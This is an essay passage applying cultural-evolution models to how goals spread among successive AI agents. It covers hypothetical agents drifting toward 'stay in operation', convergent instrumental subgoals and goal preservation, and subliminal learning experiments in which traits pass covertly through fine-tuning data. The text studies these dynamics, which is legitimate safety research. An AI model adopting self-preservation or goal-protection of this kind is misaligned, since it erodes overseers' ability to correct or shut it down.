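The equation also requires a count of offspring that doesn't depend on whether they resemble the parent. Price illustrated this with Musorgsky, who turned 11 of the 400 works in an exhibition into music. We can count the bars each picture led to without asking whether the music resembles the picture. Cultural influence is often harder to count. Lewens imagines a popular inventor whose bad gadget prompts his admirers to build a better one, which happens to match the design of an inventor nobody has noticed. If the new gadgets count as the popular inventor's offspring, the equation gives strong selection for a design nobody wants, offset by a very large transformation. If resemblance decides whose offspring they are, the selection and transformation terms are no longer separate.

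The "data" matrix has the same problem, because the size of the selection term depends on what counts as an offspring. Each "dar-ta" leads to a total of nine new utterances and each "day-ta" to only 5.1. If w counts all of them, selection favours "dar-ta" throughout, and "day-ta" wins because so many utterances switch. If w counts only self-reproduction, selection plays no part. In both cases, "day-ta" leads because of transformation.

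Whether a change counts as selection or transformation also depends on the unit counted. In one experiment that Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss, people passed on several stories at once. The stories about social life survived, the others nearly vanished, and there was little distortion. This is selection if the unit is the story, but transformation if the unit is the person, because the last people in the chain knew a different set of stories from the first. Measuring a goal distribution means counting agents, so a successor that keeps only some lines of the prompt it inherits has transformed its goals, even if it copies those lines word for word.

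Lewens recommends using the equation strictly only where parents can be identified without relying on resemblance. AI agents may sometimes meet this condition better than people do, since a log can record which agent started which. They would not meet it if each agent drew on the notes of hundreds of predecessors.

### Goal K

Suppose we know which agent each successor came from, and 20% of a population of AI agents hold goal K. (These numbers are all invented.) Holders leave 1.1 successors on average, and non-holders leave 1.0. At each handover, 10% of the successors of non-holders gain K, and 2% of the successors of holders lose it.

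If there are 1,000 agents, the 200 holders leave 220 successors, of which about 4 lose the goal. The 800 others leave 800 successors, of which 80 gain it. About 296 of the 1,020 new agents therefore hold K, and the share has risen from 20% to 29%. The terms of the Price equation are

Cov(w, z) = 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.1 − 1.0) = 0.016

E(w · Δz) = 0.2 × 1.1 × (−0.02) + 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.0756

Average fitness is 1.02. Dividing both terms by it gives 0.016 for selection and 0.074 for transformation, a total rise of 0.090. Transformation therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in the first generation.

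To follow the population further, let p be the share of holders, w₁ and w₀ the numbers of successors that holders and non-holders leave, a the rate of gaining the goal and b the rate of losing it. The share in the next generation is

p′ = [w₁(1 − b)p + w₀a(1 − p)] / [w₁p + w₀(1 − p)]

This is the replicator dynamics with switching between types added. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* gives the general form, which allows any number of types, each with its own fitness and its own chances of turning into the others.

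With these numbers, the share of holders settles at 90%. If holders had no copying advantage, it would settle at a / (a + b), or 83%. By this comparison, selection adds only about six percentage points in the long run.

Once the population has settled at 90%, selection still raises the share by a little under 0.01 per generation, but transformation now lowers it by the same amount. Non-holders are still five times as likely to switch as holders, but so few of them remain that losses outnumber gains. A researcher who arrived at this stage and applied the Price equation might conclude that selection sustains the goal against a tendency to lose it. Researchers therefore need to measure the switching rates separately for holders and non-holders, as well as the total.

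The next table shows the long-run share of holders for different copying advantages. In the last column, both switching rates are 100 times lower, which makes transmission much more accurate without changing its bias.

| Successors left by each holder (others leave 1.0) | Switching rates of 10% and 2% | Switching rates of 0.1% and 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1.0 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 1% |

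In the bottom row, selection works against the goal. With frequent switching, two-thirds of the agents still hold it, because agents gain it faster than selection can remove its holders. With rare switching, only about 1% hold it, which is roughly the rate of gain divided by the holders' disadvantage (0.001 / 0.1).

When selection and transformation favour different outcomes, which one prevails depends on fidelity. The result depends on how large the switching rates are relative to the difference in copying, so even a small copying advantage can prevail if agents rarely change their goals. When goals are copied equally, higher fidelity only delays the result, as in the chains of Bayesian learners. The population in the middle row takes between five and six handovers to move halfway from 20% to 83% when switching is frequent, and about 580 when it is rare.

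These results assume that transformation favours only one outcome. If there are several attractors, as in models by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, selection may determine which one prevails even when transformation is strong.

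## If attractors are strong, does selection still decide the outcome?

In the 1990s and early 2000s, Sperber and two other anthropologists, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, argued that selection has little influence on culture. They reasoned that people reconstruct ideas inaccurately and that strong attractors govern the reconstructions, so it can't matter much that some people draw slightly more learners than others. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted that the premises may be true of many parts of culture, but built three mathematical models to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first model, selection decides the outcome because the attractors are strong.

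### Two attractors and a slight preference

In this model, a number x between 0 and 1 represents each person's belief about some subject. In one of Henrich and Boyd's examples, the subject is the Moon. Someone at 0 thinks it is a conscious being with moods and aims, and someone at 1 thinks it is a big rock. Someone in between might believe that physical laws govern the Moon's path but that its colour shows its mood. Such mixtures are counterintuitive, so learners tend to turn them into one of the two simpler beliefs.

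At each step, everyone observes another person, infers that person's x and adopts the result. The inference leans towards one of the attractors, 0 and 1, depending on which side of a boundary m the observed value lies:

new x = x − βx, if x is below m

new x = x + β(1 − x), if x is above m

Here β is the strength of the pull. Selection favors people with a high x because they attract more learners. The chance that others learn from a person is proportional to 1 + sx, where s is the strength of selection, so someone at 1 has an advantage of s over someone at 0. Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people whose initial values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They set β to 0.5, s to 0.05 and the boundary to 0.6.

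The pull toward the attractors dominates at first. Someone who learns from a person at 0.5 ends up at 0.25, and the next learner ends up at 0.125. A line of learners that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.85 and then to 0.925. After five steps, only 3% of the distance to the attractor remains, so almost nobody holds a mixed belief. About 60% of people are near 0, because 60% of the initial values were below the boundary.

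From then on, inference changes almost nothing, since a learner who observes a 1 infers a 1. The attractors have turned a continuum into two types that reproduce accurately and differ only in the 5% advantage, so the population approximately follows the replicator dynamics. The share near 1 grows from 40% to 90% in a little over 50 steps, and to 99% in about 100. Selection determines the result even though s is only a tenth of β and most people began closer to 0. The approximation improves as the attractors get stronger. Chance can still carry a small population to 0, especially if s is very low.

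Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, summarises the result as biased transformation reducing to selection. This slightly overstates the result, because the attractors still determine which ideas can last. Even if people preferred to learn from those at 0.7, nobody would stay there, since anyone who observed 0.7 would infer 0.85. The preference could only help one of the two attractors to win. The argument also needs at least two attractors, as Henrich and Boyd point out.

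### When people can cross the boundary

Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that the result depends on a deterministic view of attraction. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a learner who observes 0.61 always moves towards 1, and no lineage crosses the boundary. Sperber's original version was probabilistic. Miśta (2018), in *The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength of Cultural Attractors*, describes the model Sperber used in 1996, a grid of 100 possible types. Each item leaves one descendant in a neighbouring cell and then disappears. The descendant is more likely to land closer to an attractor, but it can also land further away, so a lineage may wander from one attractor to another. Claidière and Sperber showed how to model this kind of attraction and argued that attraction and selection then both affect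 the outcome. As Acerbi and colleagues summarise the finding, when the two oppose each other, the end state depends on their relative strength.

A variation on Henrich and Boyd's model shows why crossing matters. It is not Claidière and Sperber's own model, and the sizes of the errors are invented. Suppose the pull is as strong as possible, so every learner ends up at exactly 0 or 1. Learners misjudge the value they observe, with errors that follow a bell curve. Those who perceive a value above 0.6 end up at 1, and those who perceive a value below it end up at 0. An error can therefore put a learner at the opposite attractor from the person they learn from. This is more likely when that person is at 1, because 1 is closer to the boundary than 0 is.

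| Typical error (standard deviation) | Switch from 1 to 0 | Switch from 0 to 1 | Long-run share at 1 without selection | Long-run share at 1 with a 5% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | almost never | almost none | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 6% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 2.3% | 20% | 28% |

Henrich and Boyd's result still holds without deterministic attraction if errors are small. When errors are large, selection adds only eight percentage points. The boundary between the attractors now also affects the final shares, because it makes one attractor easier to leave than the other. In the original model, it only determined how many people started on each side.

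The pull is equally strong in all three rows, so the phrase "strong attractor" is ambiguous. An attractor can draw in everything on its side of the boundary even if many learners cross to the other side. The effect of selection depends on how often lineages cross the boundary, compared with the advantage in being copied.

### Accuracy and the hold of an attractor

More accurate transmission should therefore help keep items near an attractor once they have reached it. Miśta tested this with 1,000 items in a square ten units wide that contained two attractors. At each step, every item produced five altered versions of itself, and one survived, with better odds for versions closer to an attractor. Miśta compares this to hearing several retellings of a story and remembering the most attractive one. Because every item leaves exactly one successor, no lineage can outgrow another.

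When each alteration moved an item by at most 0.75 units, typically 39% of the items were within one unit of an attractor, compared with about 6% if the items lay at random. This fell to 17% when each alteration moved an item by 1.25 to 2.25 units. Halving the parameter for the attractors' strength while keeping alterations small also gave 17%. An accurate process with weak attractors can therefore produce the same clustering as an inaccurate one with stronger attractors.

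Acerbi and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with a single attractor at the centre of a square. Some items changed at random and others moved towards the centre, with items already close to it more likely to move towards it. Smaller copying errors strengthened the attractor rather than locking items in wherever they happened to be, because items that had come near the centre tended to stay there.

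These results seem to conflict with those of Griffiths and Kalish, whose chains of Bayesian learners end up at the same long-run shares however accurate transmission is, as long as it isn't perfect. But their learners fill gaps in the evidence from their prior, so poor evidence gives the bias more influence. In the two simulations, much of the error scatters items in all directions, which counteracts the pull toward the attractor. Inaccurate transmission can therefore speed up attraction or weaken it, depending on what replaces the lost information.

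### Only one attractor

With a single attractor, selection can't determine which attractor wins, but it may still move the population away from it. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation*, model a trait that can take any value, such as how much to contribute to a public good. Everyone has the same bias towards a value uₚ. Another value, u_f, brings the most success, and learners are more likely to observe people whose values are close to it. They combine what they observe with their bias by Bayes's rule. The population's average settles at

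u = (uₚ/vₚ + N·u_f/v_f) / (1/vₚ + N/v_f)

where vₚ is small if the bias is strong, v_f is small if success falls off sharply away from the best value, and N is the number of people each learner observes. This is a weighted average of the two values. If people lean towards 10, success peaks at 20 and the two weights are equal, the average settles at 15. If everyone observes three times as many people, selection has three times the weight and the average settles at 17.5.

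Selection has this effect because people differ somewhat, so learners can always observe some values closer to 20. If the bias made everyone identical, selection would have no effect. When selection and the bias favour the same value, they reinforce each other. In a simulation by Mesoudi, either one alone was enough to raise a trait from about 10 to its maximum of 100, and strengthening either made it rise faster.

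### Following the majority

In Henrich and Boyd's second model, errors have no direction. Each person holds one of two ideas, A or B, and people who try to infer which one someone else holds are wrong 20% of the time. If everyone starts with A and each learner observes one person, the share holding A falls to 80% after one step, 68% after two and 61% after three, and eventually settles at half, so no tradition could last long.

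Now suppose that each learner observes ten people, makes an inference about each, and adopts the idea that seems most common. This is conformist learning. If q is the share of people who hold A and u is the error rate, the probability that a single inference comes out as A is

p = q(1 − u) + (1 − q)u

When everyone holds A, p is 0.8, so each inference has a 20% chance of being wrong. Under the majority rule, a learner adopts B if most of the ten inferences are wrong, which happens about 2% of the time if ties are split equally between A and B. A group settles at about 97% of whichever trait it starts with, so two groups can remain different in the same environment. Larger samples can make up for even less accurate inferences. If a learner observes 20 people who all hold the same trait, a 30% error rate per inference leaves about a 3% chance of adopting the other trait.

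Conformity can protect a tradition from selection as well as from error, but selection can still change such a population if it is strong enough. Henrich and Boyd show that A spreads when its holders are twice as successful and people observe others in proportion to their success. They acknowledge that a tiny advantage, which can transform a species over millions of years, would not be enough. By their formula, if A's holders had an advantage of only 10%, A would stay at about 3% in a population that started with B, because most learners who correctly observed someone with A would still see a majority with B and adopt that.

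Conformity protects much less against biased transformation. The errors in this model are equally likely in both directions. Suppose instead that people still mistake A for B 20% of the time but mistake B for A 30% of the time. Even if everybody holds B at first, A reaches 60% after seven steps and settles at about 97%. Morgan and Thompson (2020), in *Biased transformation erases traditions sustained by conformist transmission*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which people estimate the majority from a limited number of observations. Even a weak bias in these estimates made conformity less able to preserve traditions, and often unable to preserve them at all.

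Manning and colleagues suggest that neighbouring groups keep arbitrary differences because each group rewards people who follow the local norm or punishes those who don't. People who follow the norm are more successful as a result, so others prefer to learn from them. In this case, selection preserves a tradition that the shared bias would otherwise gradually eliminate, and the group itself creates the advantage of following it.

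### Improvement through bad copies

The third model is about whether a skill can keep improving when nobody copies it accurately. N learners all try to imitate the most skilled person, such as the best arrow maker. Their results typically fall short of that person's skill by an amount α and vary around this lower level with a spread β. Henrich and Boyd model the results with a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Most learners end up worse than the person they imitated, but a few do better through a lucky guess or mistake. In the next generation, everyone imitates the best of these.

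The best of N results lies, on average, β(ε + ln N) above the typical one, where ε is about 0.577 and ln is the natural logarithm. The change in average skill per generation is therefore

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

and skill improves as long as

N > e^(α/β − ε)

If the average shortfall α is 10 and the spread β is 2, the population needs more than about 83 learners to improve. If the shortfall doubles to 20 but the spread triples to 6, about 16 are enough. Learners who are worse on average may therefore produce faster progress if their mistakes differ more. Cumulative improvement in this model depends on those differences, whereas Sperber and Atran had argued that it could hardly happen if everyone formed a different version of an idea. Henrich has used the same reasoning to explain why Tasmanians lost technologies over the last 8,000 years, after their population suddenly shrank.

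The third model's assumptions strongly favour selection. All learners recognise the most skilled person and imitate only that person. The shortfall is also the same at every level of skill, so the errors don't converge on any particular form. If learners kept simplifying arrows towards some easy design, the shortfall would grow as arrows became more elaborate, and progress would stop where the shortfall matched the gain from the luckiest mistake. The model therefore shows that selection can overcome a steady bias, which is an easier case than an attractor whose pull increases with distance.

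### What this could mean for AI goals

These models all describe human learners, so applying them to the goals of AI agents is inference. Suppose first that every rewriting of the bookkeeping agents' instructions tends to move them towards "stay in operation", and that there is no other attractor. Nearly all the agents will end up with that goal, including those whose predecessors left few copies. As in the model by Manning and colleagues, selection might still affect a matter of degree, such as how much of its budget an agent spends on backups.

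Suppose instead that there are two attractors, "stay in operation" and "finish the accounts and shut down". Successors turn vague or mixed instructions into one of these goals, and almost never change one into the other. If 40% of the agents started with the first goal, a 5% advantage in copying would be enough for it to take over in roughly 100 handovers, or about two years at one handover a week. Attraction would explain why the company has these two kinds of agent and few in between, while selection would explain why one kind replaced the other.

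If successors sometimes change one goal into the other, attraction and selection both affect the final shares, as they did for goal K. A strong tendency to clarify vague instructions doesn't mean that such changes are rare. An agent might always write a clear goal for its successor and still often misread which goal its predecessor had.

Henrich and Boyd's second and third models may apply less well to AI agents than to people, because both models depend on learners making different mistakes. Ten people who misjudge what others believe will often err in different directions, so the majority corrects them. Ten agents that run on the same language model and read similar notes might all make the same mistake, and then a majority of ten would be hardly more reliable than one agent. Uniform mistakes would also slow cumulative improvement. In the arrow-making example, reducing the spread of learners'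 mistakes from 2 to 1 raises the number of learners needed from about 83 to about 12,000. Agents on the same language model vary somewhat, since their notes differ and language models usually generate text partly at random. Experiments would have to measure how much their mistakes overlap.

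## Which parts of an AI agent are copied, and which are rebuilt?

An AI agent has several parts, and a successor can receive each of them in a different way. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides what an agent can change about itself into the model, the context (its instructions and memory), the tools, and the architecture that connects them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, use a similar list. Here are the main channels through which one agent can shape the next, with a rough rating of each:

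| Channel | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Weights copied as a file | Practically perfect |
| System prompt copied as text | Perfect wording, though another model may interpret it differently |
| System prompt rewritten by a model | Anything from high to very low |
| Memory files and summaries | Often high after one rewrite, much lower after several |
| Handover notes and transcripts | The text may be exact while the goal changes |
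| Fine-tuning | High for most abilities, low for the behaviour it targets |
| Training on another model's outputs | Partial, and usually better if both models have the same base |

### Files and code

Software can copy a file of weights exactly and check the copy against the original. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection needs copying that is very accurate but not perfect, because it can't act without variation. They therefore count most computer viruses as only marginal cases of natural selection. Natural selection can act on a population of agents with identical weights only if the agents vary in something else, such as code or text.

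In the Darwin Gödel Machine, variation comes from coding agents editing their own code, while the language models that power them stay frozen (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). The system keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one to produce a modified version of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes related systems, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) treats an agent's source code as its genotype and its test results as its phenotype. This comparison leaves out the model weights, which are probably the largest thing the agents share.

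An agent made by editing its parent's code moderately resembles that parent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the main run, when two parents' scores differed by 10 points, their offspring's scores differed by about 6.5 points on average. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 programming tasks and broke about 6.

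### Text that a model rewrites

When a language model writes a new version of a text, much of the content can disappear at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. In the paper's own method, the model proposes small additions and ordinary software merges them into a list, so existing entries mostly keep their wording.

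Losses can also build up gradually. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to a set of puzzles and had it turn them into general lessons, updating its memory as it went. On 33 puzzles that it could solve without any memory, its average success rate fell from 58.5% to 38.5% after ten passes. In a test with 19 puzzles, success fell from 100% to 53% after ten rounds when the model updated its memory one puzzle at a time, but stayed at 100% even after 50 rounds when it worked from all the solutions together. The solutions were the same, so the repeated rewriting caused the loss. A successor that inherits only a summary can't go back to the original solutions.

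Some successors inherit the full record of what their predecessor did. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt told the agents to maximise profit, while other messages pressed them to favour the environment. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but the newer models kept to profit almost perfectly for 30 steps. Each newer model then took over from the same run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. All of them had the same record, word for word, so the difference presumably came from how they interpreted it.

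Text can also take on a new role without changing its wording. Chen and colleagues describe how the same content may be harmless in a conversation, risky as a lasting memory, and more dangerous still as a workflow rule. For example, a bookkeeping agent might note that it "kept running overnight to finish the accounts", and a successor might treat this as standard procedure.

### Subliminal learning

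Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The new model starts with an exact copy of the old weights. Training then either changes those weights or, in a method called LoRA, keeps them fixed and adds a small set of adjustments. The examples often come from another model, the teacher, whose answers the new model, the student, learns to imitate.

A student can pick up more than the answers seem to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises their result, a student can inherit a teacher's trait from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, as long as both share a base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

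1. Tell a teacher model in its system prompt that it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a student on these answers. The student is the same model without the prompt about wolves.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal with 50 different prompts, 100 times each.

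This training raised the share of the student model's answers that mentioned a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4% with the best LoRA setting. But the share was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard system prompt that the student had seen during training, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect with full training, though in a much smaller model.

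Tang and colleagues also measured how much the shared base matters. They compared their students with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

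Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered ordinary requests. Training on those answers alone improved letter counting by 32.5 points in a student with the same base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

But a shared base isn't strictly necessary. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This signal was less hidden, because the probabilities included those for the animal's name.

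*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why the base model matters. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Telling a teacher to love cats shifts these internal numbers in a particular direction, which also slightly affects the digits it writes. Training on those digits shifts the student's internal numbers in nearly the same direction. If the student has the same base model as the teacher, that direction represents a love of cats in the student too, but other models represent concepts differently. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

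The student reconstructs the trait from slight patterns in the teacher's output. It doesn't copy the trait the way software copies a prompt, because the trait appears nowhere in the data. But the reconstruction involves no reasoning about the teacher's preferences, and Heyes might call the process replication because it is involuntary.

The students' errors also suggest reconstruction. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers different favourite colours, animals and cities. In 678 of 900 cases, the student's preference for something else rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite, and in 508 cases a closely related preference did. With a teacher that loved vermilion, the student's probability of answering "red" rose more than 50,000-fold from a tiny starting value, while "vermilion" rose by only about 17%. This resembles the way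 children who hear different samples of "red" settle on nearly the same shade. However, Zhao and Zhong trained only one generation of students, so a longer chain might not end at red, and favourite colours are very different from an agent's goals.

### Shared weights as a factor of attraction

Agents with identical weights have the same underlying dispositions, which affect the result whenever an agent rewrites a prompt, shortens its notes or interprets a record. If these dispositions favour a certain outcome, they favour it in every line of agents and at every handover. Exact copying of the weights can therefore produce attraction in the text that agents pass on. Human colour vision has a similar effect on colour words, and it also depends on the accurate copying of genes, but people differ from one another far more than copies of a file do.

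Suppose, using invented figures, that model A adds "stay in operation" to 17% of the prompts that lack it and drops it from 2% of those that have it. By the formula used for goal K, a / (a + b), the line ends up in 89% of prompts if every agent runs on model A. If they all run on model B, which has the opposite rates, it ends up in 11%. If each handover uses one of the two models at random, the share settles at 50%. In a population that runs on a single model, no other model offsets its bias, and switching models could shift the whole population. If all agents use model A, the transformation term of the Price equation would be zero for their weights, but not for the goals in their prompts.

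Experiments with summaries provide the best evidence for this effect. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project decisions in a long conversation, each different from the usual choice. One decision was that the software should retry a failed request seven times instead of three. A language model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised the summary. 91% of the decisions survived one summary, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. The model continued confidently without the lost decisions, and Zahn and Chana describe the drift as "toward the reasonable default, not random noise".

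By contrast, when a summary left out data about drugs, the model replied that it didn't know the answer. Losing information therefore leads to attraction only if the model has something to replace it with.

The experiment doesn't show how strong the attraction is, because the counts record whether a decision survived but not what replaced it. It may also miss part of the effect, because a decision that matched the default would have seemed to survive every summary, even if the text no longer mentioned it.

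The logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine contain a more ambiguous example. Three different failures, from two different parents, each led to a proposal to let agents edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. One language model wrote the proposals throughout the run, so its dispositions may explain the repetition. But the agents may also have shared a clumsy editing tool, which would be an ecological factor. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), models rewrote their own system prompts, and the point at which they stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction.

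Selection probably contributed more than shared weights to the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. Its best agent solved 50% of the test tasks. Simulations by He reached a median of 51% with edits that did not improve agents on average, because the system favoured agents with high scores. In a run where every working agent replaced its parent regardless of score, the best result in 80 rounds was 23%, up from 20% at the start. Shared weights may thus influence which changes agents propose, while selection determines which of those changes last.

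### Common descent

All agents may share a goal simply because training put it into the weights. Every copy then has the goal from the beginning, just as every copy of a program has the same bugs. In that case, the goal never spread through the population, so both terms of the Price equation are zero and neither selection nor attraction is needed to explain it.

This is correct for any goal that the first agent already had. Training then explains the goal, and anyone who finds the same goal in a thousand copies of one model should consider that explanation first.

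Common descent does not fully explain a shared goal if the first agent lacked it. The bookkeeping agents ran on the same weights when 10% of them had the goal and when 86% did, so the weights alone can't explain the change. The weights may have contained a tendency to write "stay in operation" all along, but how far that tendency spreads the goal depends on how often agents rewrite their instructions and how much of the old text they keep. In Zahn and Chana's experiment, the model recalled all 20 unusual decisions as long as it had the full conversation. Common descent would explain why copies of that model fall back on the same defaults, but they needed to do so only because summaries had replaced the full conversation.

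Shared weights also can't account for a goal that exists only in text. An agent that still retries seven times got that number from its notes, not from its training. In the trading simulation, the drift passed from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, two models with different weights.

The text can have a common origin, as when a company gives the same prompt to thousands of agents. Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers share improvements across lineages, which mixes the lines of descent. An agent may get its weights from one source, its tools from another and its instructions from a third, so common descent has to be established separately for each part. The objection would be weakest if agents on different models arrived at the same goal without exchanging any text. Even then, the models might have similar dispositions because their developers trained them on much of the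 same writing.

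## Would convergent instrumental goals act as attractors?

In the example of the bookkeeping agents, 17% of the successors whose inherited instructions lacked "stay in operation" added something like it. Means-end reasoning could explain why. An agent that works out what its task requires may conclude that it has to keep running, whatever its predecessor wrote. The full argument is an inference that combines Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning with attraction theory:

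1. An agent with a task works out which means the task requires.
2. Many different tasks require some of the same means, such as staying in operation or having enough computing power.
3. At a handover, the successor receives its task, but the account of its predecessor's subgoals may be garbled or missing.
4. The successor can derive the shared subgoals again from the task.
5. These subgoals therefore keep returning in every line of agents, even if no agent copies them from another.

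If this is right, "stay in operation" is an attractor and means-end reasoning is the factor of attraction. The successor uses its knowledge of the task to restore the subgoal, much as the student corrected the lecturer's spelling. The agent's surroundings also matter, because the subgoal is useful only where something might stop the agent.

### Three handovers

Suppose that three agents take over from predecessors whose notes don't mention staying in operation. One monitors a pump for six months. Another has to deliver a report by five o'clock and has no other work. The third answers customers' emails, and a standby agent can replace it at any moment. An agent that reasons well would restore the subgoal if

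V × (s₁ − s₀) > c

where V is the value of completing the task, s₁ is the chance of success if the agent keeps running, s₀ is the chance if it stops, and c is the cost of pursuing the subgoal, including any conflict with the agent's other goals. With invented numbers, a V of 100 and a c of 5, the three cases look like this:

| Agent | Success if it keeps running | Success if it stops | Gain | Restores the subgoal? |
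|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump monitor | 98% | 40% | 58 | Yes |
| Report writer, after delivery | 100% | 100% | 0 | No |
| Email agent | 98% | 97% | 1 | No |

Small changes can reverse these results. If the machine is due to restart at four o'clock, the report writer has a reason to stay in operation, but only until five. If the standby agent would succeed only 80% of the time, the email agent gains 18 points by continuing and restores the subgoal. The pump monitor might leave the subgoal out if the operators have said they may stop the monitor at any time and it values obeying them at more than 58 points.

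Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. Convergent instrumental goals are therefore stronger attractors in populations whose tasks are long and can't be handed to another agent than in those whose tasks are short or easy to hand over.

### Does anything pass from one agent to the next?

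An agent that works out a subgoal alone hasn't learned it from anyone, so it may be wrong to call this cultural transmission. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a similar distinction in 1992, using the term "evoked culture" for similarities that arise because people with the same psychology respond to the same circumstances. They imagined identical jukeboxes that choose a song according to their location and the time. All the jukeboxes in one city would play the same song, though none had copied it from another.

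For the pump monitors, this objection is largely correct. Suppose nine in ten monitors derive the subgoal when it is missing from their notes, and each handover loses it from the notes 30% of the time. At each handover, the chance of gaining the subgoal is then 0.9 and the chance of losing it is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the share of monitors with the subgoal settles at 0.9 / 0.93, or 97%. Without notes from predecessors, it would be 90%. Inheritance adds only seven points, and the other 90 are better described as "evoked" than "transmitted".

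But the successor could not have derived the subgoal without receiving the task, which acts as a trigger rather than a model to copy. The objection also doesn't affect the contrast with selection, because the change counts as transformation in the Price equation whether or not anyone calls it culture.

### Would agents protect the goals they have?

Omohundro and Bostrom also listed goal preservation among the convergent goals. If agents take care to pass on their goals unchanged, their successors should inherit those goals more faithfully and have fewer gaps to fill.

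Gallow's analysis supports goal preservation more than any other item on Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and calculates which choices they would make rational. In one case, Sia can keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Changing its desires leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets Sia choose the one it prefers of two others. Keeping them is therefore more likely than not to be the better choice. If the values Sia assigns to the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping is better two times in three.

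Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by then it no longer has that goal. They argue that the agent therefore never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks it is irrational for her to decide not to press it, because she still has the goal when she decides and pressing the button is necessary to achieve it. Southan answered a similar objection by saying that an agent can foresee the failure and still regard it as irrelevant, because the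 agent will no longer have the goal by then.

Much of the dispute depends on which goals an agent uses to judge the future. An agent that judges all later times by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal, but one that judges each moment by the goal it will have then lacks this reason, and might even prefer to acquire goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan accepts that AI systems may judge the future by their present goals, but says that instrumental rationality alone doesn't make them do so.

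Even protective agents would not necessarily weaken the attractor. An agent has a reason to pass on its final goal accurately, since a successor with a different goal would work toward something else. It has much less reason to pass on subgoals that the successor can work out for itself. Copying the final goal accurately would help each successor reach the same subgoals, even if the notes about subgoals were as careless as before. The objection does hold where agents copy their entire prompts word for word. In that case, agents rarely gain or lose a subgoal, and even a small difference in copying can decide the result, as with goal K.

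### Does the subgoal last?

An agent that adopts "stay in operation" as a subgoal for one task need not keep it for the next. An agent writing a report due at five o'clock might want to keep running until then and be indifferent a minute later. If every successor recalculates its subgoals for each task, the population never acquires a lasting goal, only a series of temporary ones that happen to match.

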